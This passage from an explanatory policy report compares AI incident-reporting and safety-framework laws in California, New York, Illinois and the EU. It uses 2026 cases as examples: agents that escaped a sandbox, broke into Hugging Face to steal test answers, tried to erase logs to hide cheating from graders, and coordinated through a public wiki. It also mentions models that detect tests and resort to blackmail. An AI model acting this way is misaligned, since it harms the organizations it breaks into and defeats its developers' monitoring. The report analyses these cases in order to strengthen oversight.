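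OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards reasonably well, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage research, however good it is at hacking. But SB 53 binds a developer to its framework, and OpenAI's framework did not state the extra condition plainly. OpenAI explained the condition in a different document, on the day it needed the condition to apply. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him at all.

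Because the sentence is ambiguous, it can also support OpenAI's reading, so the company's admission does not prove the Midas Project right. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but conceded that it has no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

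The ambiguity may help OpenAI more against the charge that it made false statements than against the charge that it failed to follow its framework. SB 53's ban on false statements has a good-faith exception, which could cover what the company said about its compliance, but on a plain reading the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. It is an open question whether a court would interpret an unclear promise in favor of the company that wrote it, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

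California's attorney general has not answered it publicly. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Rewriting the promises

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. The last part matters most, because a developer that finds a promise inconvenient can rewrite it, at the risk of only criticism, instead of risking a fine for breaking it.

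Some companies were weakening their frameworks before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but by August it wrote only "we may notify". It also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind had tied one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research to a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, but in the next version it referred only to a substantial acceleration over "historical rates".

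The companies gave no clear justification for such changes, so the researchers could not tell whether the changes reflected learning or a retreat from earlier commitments. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, which should make this easier to judge.

Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3, released in February 2026, and explained the change well. Earlier versions publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 replaced that pledge with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on where its competitors stand.

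Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the change, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge in a later revision of their study. The case for the change is that a laboratory that stops alone loses ground, while a rival that may be less careful develops the dangerous capability anyway. Anthropic had already made a version of this argument in its previous policy, where it wrote that if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and that it might lower its own requirements. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds can disadvantage the companies that respect them.

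If every company reasons this way and measures its own risk against what others have released, one company's lower standard becomes the next company's baseline. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic and OpenAI have both since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop together on verifiable terms.

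SB 53 may not have covered the pledge Anthropic dropped. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its title suggests that Anthropic wrote it to satisfy laws like California's. If so, the company can be fined for departing from that framework, but SB 53 may not require it to keep the more ambitious promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both documents.

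SB 53 may discourage the precise commitments that would make frameworks informative. A developer that commits to a specific number can be fined for missing it, while a promise to act "as appropriate" gives the state very little to enforce. A careful lawyer might therefore advise any developer to keep its commitments vague.

### What safety tests can establish

Even if a developer made precise promises and kept every one, most of those promises would concern tests in which evaluators give the model tasks and watch what it does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests cannot support the most important claims in this area, however well a company runs them.

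Their argument depends on the difference between showing that a model has a property and showing that it lacks one. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, evaluators know that it can. If it behaves honestly throughout, they learn less, because a model that concealed an objective during testing would leave the same record. More tests of the same type don't distinguish the honest model from the deceptive one. As evidence that the worry is practical, Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use and resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions. In early December 2026, the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a one-line notice that OpenAI also says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

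Evaluators would have to look inside the model to see the difference. One technique, the linear probe, is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it answers. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Probes need access to the model's weights or activations, which independent evaluators don't normally get. Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that each of 21 laws and policies implicitly assumes with the access evaluators have in practice. They place SB 53 in the worst category, where the tools and access needed to close the gap are not in use at scale.

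That rating overstates the problem in one respect, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe its assessments and summarize the results, which it can do truthfully without proving that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies a statute from what an outsider could verify. They also accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as bounds on a specific ability, and that methods for looking inside models are not yet mature enough to replace such tests.

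The argument applies most directly to the conclusions that companies draw, as in OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI can support the claim that the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy in the company's tests. But on OpenAI's reading, whether the special safeguards were required depended on the stronger claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

### Whether imperfect disclosure is still useful

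Disclosure laws have a poor record in other fields, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to three gaps. A law may demand information that doesn't serve its stated aim. The state may be unable to check that the information is accurate. Accurate information may also change nothing, because readers can't use it or it puts no pressure on companies. The paper is about training data and draws on the history of nutrition labels, but frameworks have the same weaknesses. A company can cover all ten required topics in its framework without saying when it would hold back a model. Cal OES sees only summaries, and few customers choose a chatbot based on its developer's danger thresholds.

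Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that current frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own practice than to outsiders who want to hold them to account. But they defend publication because it allows comparison. Once one company commits to a practice, its competitors can no longer claim that it's impractical. Anthropic, for instance, promises a compliance review by an outside firm roughly once a year, and G42 promises annual external audits, so a company that refuses outside review has to explain why. Investors and regulators can also see which gaps the whole industry shares, and legislators can write rules to fill them.

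The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex supports this defense. The Midas Project, which has no special access to OpenAI, compared a published framework with a published safety report and found what it considered a breach. OpenAI had to explain its reasoning in public within days. Outsiders could also document line by line how xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their promises, because both the old and new versions were available.

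Outside criticism has had much less visible effect on what companies do next. Four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause while reviewers were grading them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still asking for measurable thresholds, whose absence they had noted in earlier editions. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in saying so, and participation in the survey gives his claim only modest support. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies also answered the survey for the previous edition, and xAI, a past respondent, did not return the latest one.

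## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers of every size to report *critical safety incidents*, which the three states define in the same words. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report *serious incidents*, a category that covers more kinds of harm and has a much lower damage threshold.

### The four categories

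The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
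- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation meant to provoke such conduct, and thereby shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Under this category, a company therefore has to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to an injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, the service might use the model for months before anyone was hurt, and the company might never learn that its model was involved.

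The acts do not specify whether the harm from a catastrophic risk must actually exceed the thresholds in its definition (50 people or $1 billion), but the natural reading is that it must. Suppose terrorists killed 30 people with a chemical weapon that a model had helped them design. The attack would fall below the 50-person threshold, and it would probably not fit the other categories either, since nobody stole the weights and the model did what its users asked.

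A loss-of-control incident must be reported if it injures even one person. The acts don't define loss of control, and property damage alone does not qualify under this category. A break-in by AI agents into another company's computers, like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, does not meet the condition if nobody is physically hurt.

California's lawmakers added some of these injury requirements late, in amendments that narrowed the bill in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before then, some of the categories also covered events that had not yet harmed anyone.

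### Deception of the developer

Only the deception category can apply before harm has occurred, so it is the most likely to give a regulator early warning. It has several conditions, and an event must meet all of them.

Deception by a model is reportable only if it is aimed at the model's developer and subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. Lying to a customer or tricking another company's security system does not qualify. Neither does exaggerating to the staff who assigned a coding task how much of it is finished, because that leaves the controls intact.

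Developers often build tests designed to elicit deception from a model, and without the exclusion for evaluations they might have to report the results of this safety research. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit this behavior, so it does not seem to apply if a model unexpectedly disables its monitoring during a test of something else, such as its skill at hacking. The model does not have to be on the market, so deception during training or internal use can also be reportable.

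The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply because the acts set no baseline for the increase. A developer could compare the risk after the event with its own latest assessment, with the risk from the previous model or with the risk it would expect from a model that never deceives. The condition probably covers a model that switches off its logs and tries to copy itself to an outside server, but not one that fakes a single test result to hide a skipped step. Much of what developers see is likely to fall between these examples, and developers make the first judgment themselves. If a developer wrongly decides that an event does not meet the condition, it files no report, and the regulator may never learn that there was a decision to review.

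The duty to report also depends on the developer noticing the incident. Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioral tests applies here too, because if a model successfully deceives its developer, the developer won't know there is anything to report.

### Deadlines

| Regime | Ordinary deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Cal OES |
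| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A determination that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | The new office in DFS |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| European Union | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the Code's safety chapter | For signatories, awareness that the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

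The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The second deadline is meant to stop a company from delaying its report by putting off its determination. But the text doesn't say "whichever is earlier", so a company that reported late might argue that it was entitled to wait for its own determination. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem by using only the reasonable-belief standard.

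California's word "discovering" is open to a similar argument. Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer notices that a monitoring tool has been returning false data. On Thursday, logs show that the model falsified the data to hide an attempt to copy its own weights. On March 15, an internal review concludes that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois, a report would be due by Sunday, March 7, since the 72 hours run through the weekend. In New York, it would be due the same day, or by March 18 if the company's reading of "or" prevailed. In California, it would be due by March 19 if the company discovered the incident when it saw the logs, or by March 30 if it did so only when the review ended.

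All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority need not be the agency that receives ordinary reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) treats the emergency notice in Illinois as separate from the 72-hour report, so a developer there should plan to send both.

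The emergency rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If a company finds that a user is close to completing a biological weapon with its model's help, but nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one, the event fits none of the four categories. Read literally, the acts do not require the company to call the police in that case, though most companies presumably would, and other laws may require it.

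Smaller developers have the same deadlines as large ones, but in all three states only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

### What a report contains and who can read it

A report under the state acts must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. Developers don't have to explain the cause or say what they have done in response. They may file an amended report if they learn more, but are not required to.

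Members of the public can report incidents too. California's portal is already open, and on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, Cal OES invites developers and the public to use it confidentially. The state agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else. California and Illinois also encourage, but do not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the frontier threshold.

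The reports are exempt from all three states' public records laws, so the public cannot demand them from the agency. A company can still publish its own account, and officials can share reports within government. California's attorney general and Cal OES may send them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office has wider discretion over sharing reports and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

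The public will see only yearly reports with anonymized and aggregated information. Cal OES has to produce them from January 1, 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency that had reviewed only one incident might have to describe it in very general terms or risk revealing which developer was involved.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

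Large developers must also send all three states the regular summaries of internal-use risk described earlier. The default schedule in each state is every three months. In Illinois and New York, the agency must agree to any other schedule.

Incident reports cover events that have already happened, while the summaries can give a regulator information about a model before anything goes wrong, even if the public doesn't yet know the model exists. A regulator is also most likely to learn from the summaries about near misses inside a company, such as a model that nearly evaded its monitoring, if the developer chooses to include them.

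A developer must summarize "any assessment" it has made of these risks, but this provision doesn't say how often it must make one. This is a weakness, because a company that assessed internal use once a year might have little to send in most quarters. However, the company's framework must describe how it assesses and manages such risks, and if the company promised more frequent assessments there, it would have to carry them out.

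An earlier version of SB 53 would have made information about these assessments public, but according to the California committee, amendments replaced this disclosure with confidential summaries. California's provision on sharing information within government mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries. New York's provision expressly allows its office to share the summaries with other agencies.

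New York's confidentiality rule may contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from disclosure the reports on internal use that developers make under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. California's law, which New York copied, puts the duty in the earlier of the two corresponding sections. New York's drafters seem to have moved the duty without correcting the reference. A court would probably apply the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, but someone seeking the reports could argue that it doesn't cover them.

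### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
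- serious harm to property or the environment.

In the EU, a single death could be a serious incident even if the model contributed only indirectly, for example if a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide and the user did so. In California, that death would probably not be reportable unless the developer had lost control of the model. The EU also covers discrimination and other violations of rights, which the American laws leave out. But the EU definition has no counterpart to the deception category, so if a model sabotaged its developer's monitoring without harming anyone, the incident could be reportable in California but not in the EU.

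Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act does not turn this phrase into a number of days for these providers. The Code of Practice does, and its deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm:

| Outcome | Deadline for signatories' first report |
|---|---|
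| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects a causal link. The deadline is longer for a death than for a failing power grid or a stolen model, possibly because the latter two can go on causing damage, so the authorities can do more if they hear of them quickly. A signatory must tell the AI Office about a serious theft of weights within five days, even if it would not have to report the theft to Cal OES.

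Signatories write much fuller reports than the American laws require. They describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and their response, and eventually analyze the root cause. They send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final report within 60 days. Meta, which did not sign, has only the Act's general phrase as guidance.

### What other industries have learned

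Nuclear operators, airlines and hospitals have reported incidents for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed the American reporting systems in those three industries and in pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail and workplace safety. It found that few systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for harm. The two goals call for different designs, because people who expect a fine have a reason not to volunteer what they know.

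Mandatory reporting suits the goal of accountability, and some evidence suggests that it changes behavior. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because the companies became more careful. Mandates also give regulators reports they might not otherwise get. By one estimate, 90 percent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from device manufacturers that have to file them.

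But a mandate's effectiveness depends on how it defines what companies must report. When US requirements on car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that defects existed or claimed they were unrelated to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems investigators had identified. Some data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this gap had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves AI developers at least as much room to dispute what they must report.

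The states' focus on actual injury also has a drawback, since an industry can learn most from near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same pattern. If they do, the state laws will miss nearly all of them, apart from the few that meet the deception test.

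A mandate could reasonably leave out near misses. A low threshold can overwhelm an agency with reports of little value, and companies would face penalties over events that hurt no one. Other industries usually collect near misses through voluntary systems, and researchers broadly agree that companies and workers who report their own near misses should not be punished. None of the three states has set up a protected, voluntary channel for developers to report near misses.

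The best-known confidential incident-reporting system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator. Pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

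The three states differ in how close they come to this model. California's reports go to Cal OES, an emergency agency, and its attorney general brings the penalty cases, so the office that receives a report is somewhat separate from the one that might sue. New York's reports go to DFS, a regulator that writes rules and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), already has experience with cyber incident reports from the firms it supervises. Illinois sends every incident report straight to its attorney general, the only official who can seek penalties for failures to report or to follow a framework. That makes enforcement easier, but it gives developers more reason not to report an event when they are unsure whether it qualifies. None of the three reporting provisions bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In a survey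 of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

But copying aviation might not work for AI. American railroads tried the same approach, also with NASA as the neutral recipient, and only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim think AI developers could be just as reluctant, because they compete intensely and already withhold technical details about their models. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, and the AI industry has almost no unions. A regulator that cooperates closely with developers could also become too friendly to them.

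Opening the state portals to the public is of limited help, because people harmed by an AI system will probably complain first to the company whose product they were using. In a European Commission survey, 81 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and only 10 percent told a public authority. Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for such complaints, and that some existing forms did not ask what harm had occurred.

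## Did incident reporting work when AI agents escaped from tests in 2026?

State officials said that California's law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face, and then OpenAI, chose to publish information about it. In the EU, OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the regulator, but the regulator says it lacks a complete overview and learned of some cases from the press.

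### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment with no direct internet access. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the unreleased model carried out most of the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, and the attack caused no physical injuries.

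The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the statement in which OpenAI (2026) first took responsibility, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Axios reported the two early warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
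| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 9–13 | Agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face |
| Week of July 13 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and shuts it out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
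| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies compare evidence |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI adds that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI behavior, publish an outside analysis |

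Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring software flagged the attack, and the company reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events and told law enforcement. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were the attackers until four days after that disclosure.

A legal deadline would have changed little after July 20, because OpenAI published within about a day of finding out. If California's law had applied, a report would have been due in the first days of August. OpenAI's announcement would even have met the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will impose from January 2027.

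OpenAI lost time before the attack. It had seen agents misbehaving about six weeks beforehand and had an alert about two weeks beforehand, and it concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. The company also estimates, in hindsight, that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed much more than the state could have demanded in an incident report. Its technical report runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), while SB 53 requires little more than a date, a reason and a short description. But OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. Fortune reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the events of July 7 to 13, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the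 period as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude the warning signs from May. Mission Local adds that the reviewers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. Most of what is known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

### Did California's law cover the breach?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident are easy to rule out because they require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, a model that deceives its developer, is harder to judge.

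*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, tested the breach against the conditions of that category and found it unclear whether the law applied. But the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

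The text of the law supports Arnold and Llerena. In AGORA's copy, the exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The behavior is deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on software supplied for the purpose. It wanted to know whether a model could find and exploit a flaw by itself, so an agent that stole the answer defeated the point of the test. KQED's reading works only if "this behavior" means hacking in general. A company could argue that a test which rewards breaking through security controls also invites attacks on the company's own controls, but the exclusion is worded more narrowly than that.

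When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing from OpenAI. OpenAI has since answered much of that question in a technical report. The models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to conceal that they had cheated, and they stated this aim explicitly in their written reasoning. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. It found little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers as well as the automated graders.

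The failure of these attempts probably doesn't matter legally, because the law covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and "to subvert" describes a purpose. It is less certain that an automated grader counts as monitoring, since OpenAI could argue that a grader only scores a test and isn't meant to control the model.

Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". There is a reasonable case that this one did. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and described the abilities involved as a critical shift in the security landscape. But the damage was far below $1 billion, and the condition would exclude almost nothing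 if any increase in possible harm were enough, since nearly every improvement in a model's abilities increases it somewhat.

The conditions are also hard to apply together because, on a plain reading, the deception itself must occur in a way that demonstrates the increased risk. The most alarming conduct was the break-in at Hugging Face, while the clearest deception was an attempt to hide cheating from OpenAI's graders. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. That looks more like subverting a developer's controls, but a break-in does not necessarily involve deception. A prosecutor could argue that all of this was one course of conduct, and a court might agree, but OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report.

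Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though the risk condition supports it much better than the exclusion for evaluations does. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but this incident was unusual. The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, and the legislature wanted reports so that the government could respond to emerging risks.

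The result is also odd given California's older data breach law, which, as KQED notes, requires hacked companies to reveal that they have lost data. A victim can therefore have a duty to tell the public about an attack when the company whose model carried it out does not.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but did not regard the work as finished. He later told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. The public cannot easily find out because incident reports are confidential.

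### Cases that nobody noticed at the time

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, described the review at the August 10 hearing, which is transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The test environments were accidentally connected to the internet, and the models treated what they found there as part of the exercise. Guru said the models had used very basic techniques and that no customer data was affected. Anthropic halted the testing, told the organizations and asked an outside group to review the incidents.

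Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests to April, about three months before Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July. Anthropic might never have found the breaches if OpenAI's case had not prompted it to look.

These cases fit California's definition even less well than the Hugging Face breach. On Guru's account, the models deceived nobody and didn't set out to escape. The cause was a mistake in setting up the tests, and SB 53 covers a developer's own mistake only if it leads to injury or catastrophic harm. The state laws also don't expressly require developers to search their old test logs, and the methods developers set out in their frameworks for identifying incidents could miss events like these.

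KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. When it published the article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Axios reports that Meta disclosed one in the following weeks. The other developers' silence is weak evidence that they had no such failures, because some may not have searched as thoroughly as Anthropic did.

Four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a collaborative German website for software developers, as a message board between May 11 and July 2. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, the researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The agents stored results, passed each other links and answers, and left hints for agents that came later. Some also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

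The researchers could reconstruct all this because the edits were on a public website. If the agents had used a private server, outsiders would have had no such trail. The activity ended almost four weeks before July 28, when OpenAI updated its account of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said then that it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale, and it did not mention DseWiki. The statement may have been accurate, because OpenAI was comparing other cases with the compromise of an entire platform. But even an accurate statement can leave the public unaware of other incidents while a company's own review continues.

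Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the DseWiki case either. The edits injured nobody, and most of the known activity was agents leaving notes for one another, which would be hard to present as a catastrophic risk.

### What the European Commission learned

The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies whether or not an incident involves deception or increases catastrophic risk. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in early November, when asked, that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their agents' escapes to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

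In the same conversation she said that the Commission lacked an overall view and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She thought this was partly because the companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The AI Office had just sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

Her two statements can both be true, since a company can report every incident it knows about and still leave large gaps in what the regulator knows. The European rules produced reports on events that California did not require anyone to report, and they gave the AI Office a basis for asking further questions. But the Code of Practice's deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so no deadline could have started for Anthropic's three cases until the company searched its logs.

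The European public has learned little from these reports. After the DseWiki case became known, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but he declined to say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the case promptly or only when the researchers were about to publish. The reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not punish a company for ignoring it until it gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, after the events at Hugging Face and DseWiki.

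### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if it causes no harm. They would also require reports of other events likely to change governments' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safeguards. Developers would no longer have to prove deception before an event qualified. Dropping the injury requirements would undo one of the late amendments to SB 53.

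Under such a rule, the June 27 alert would probably have been reportable, and the state could have known of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack might still have happened. SB 53's incident-reporting provisions give Cal OES no power to stop a test, and OpenAI's staff, who knew far more about the system, looked at the alert and let the test continue. A state official with a one-paragraph summary might well have made the same judgment. The report would have been more useful afterwards, as a dated record of what the company knew.

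Other proposals concern unreleased models. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, who called most existing AI rules "fundamentally limited" because they don't cover a developer's internal use of its models. California's law is a partial exception because its incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk can cover unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena would go further by requiring developers to report regularly on their most capable unreleased models and setting minimum requirements for the assessments behind those reports.

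They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know what to ask until after an incident. In July they asked whether OpenAI had seen similar behavior before the breach. OpenAI answered five weeks later in a report it published voluntarily. An agency that could demand documents might have gotten the answer in July, and it would not have had to accept limits set by the company.

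Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called on August 3 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to toughen its AI law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wants California to require monitoring for potential serious incidents while frontier models are being trained and evaluated. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to keep models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

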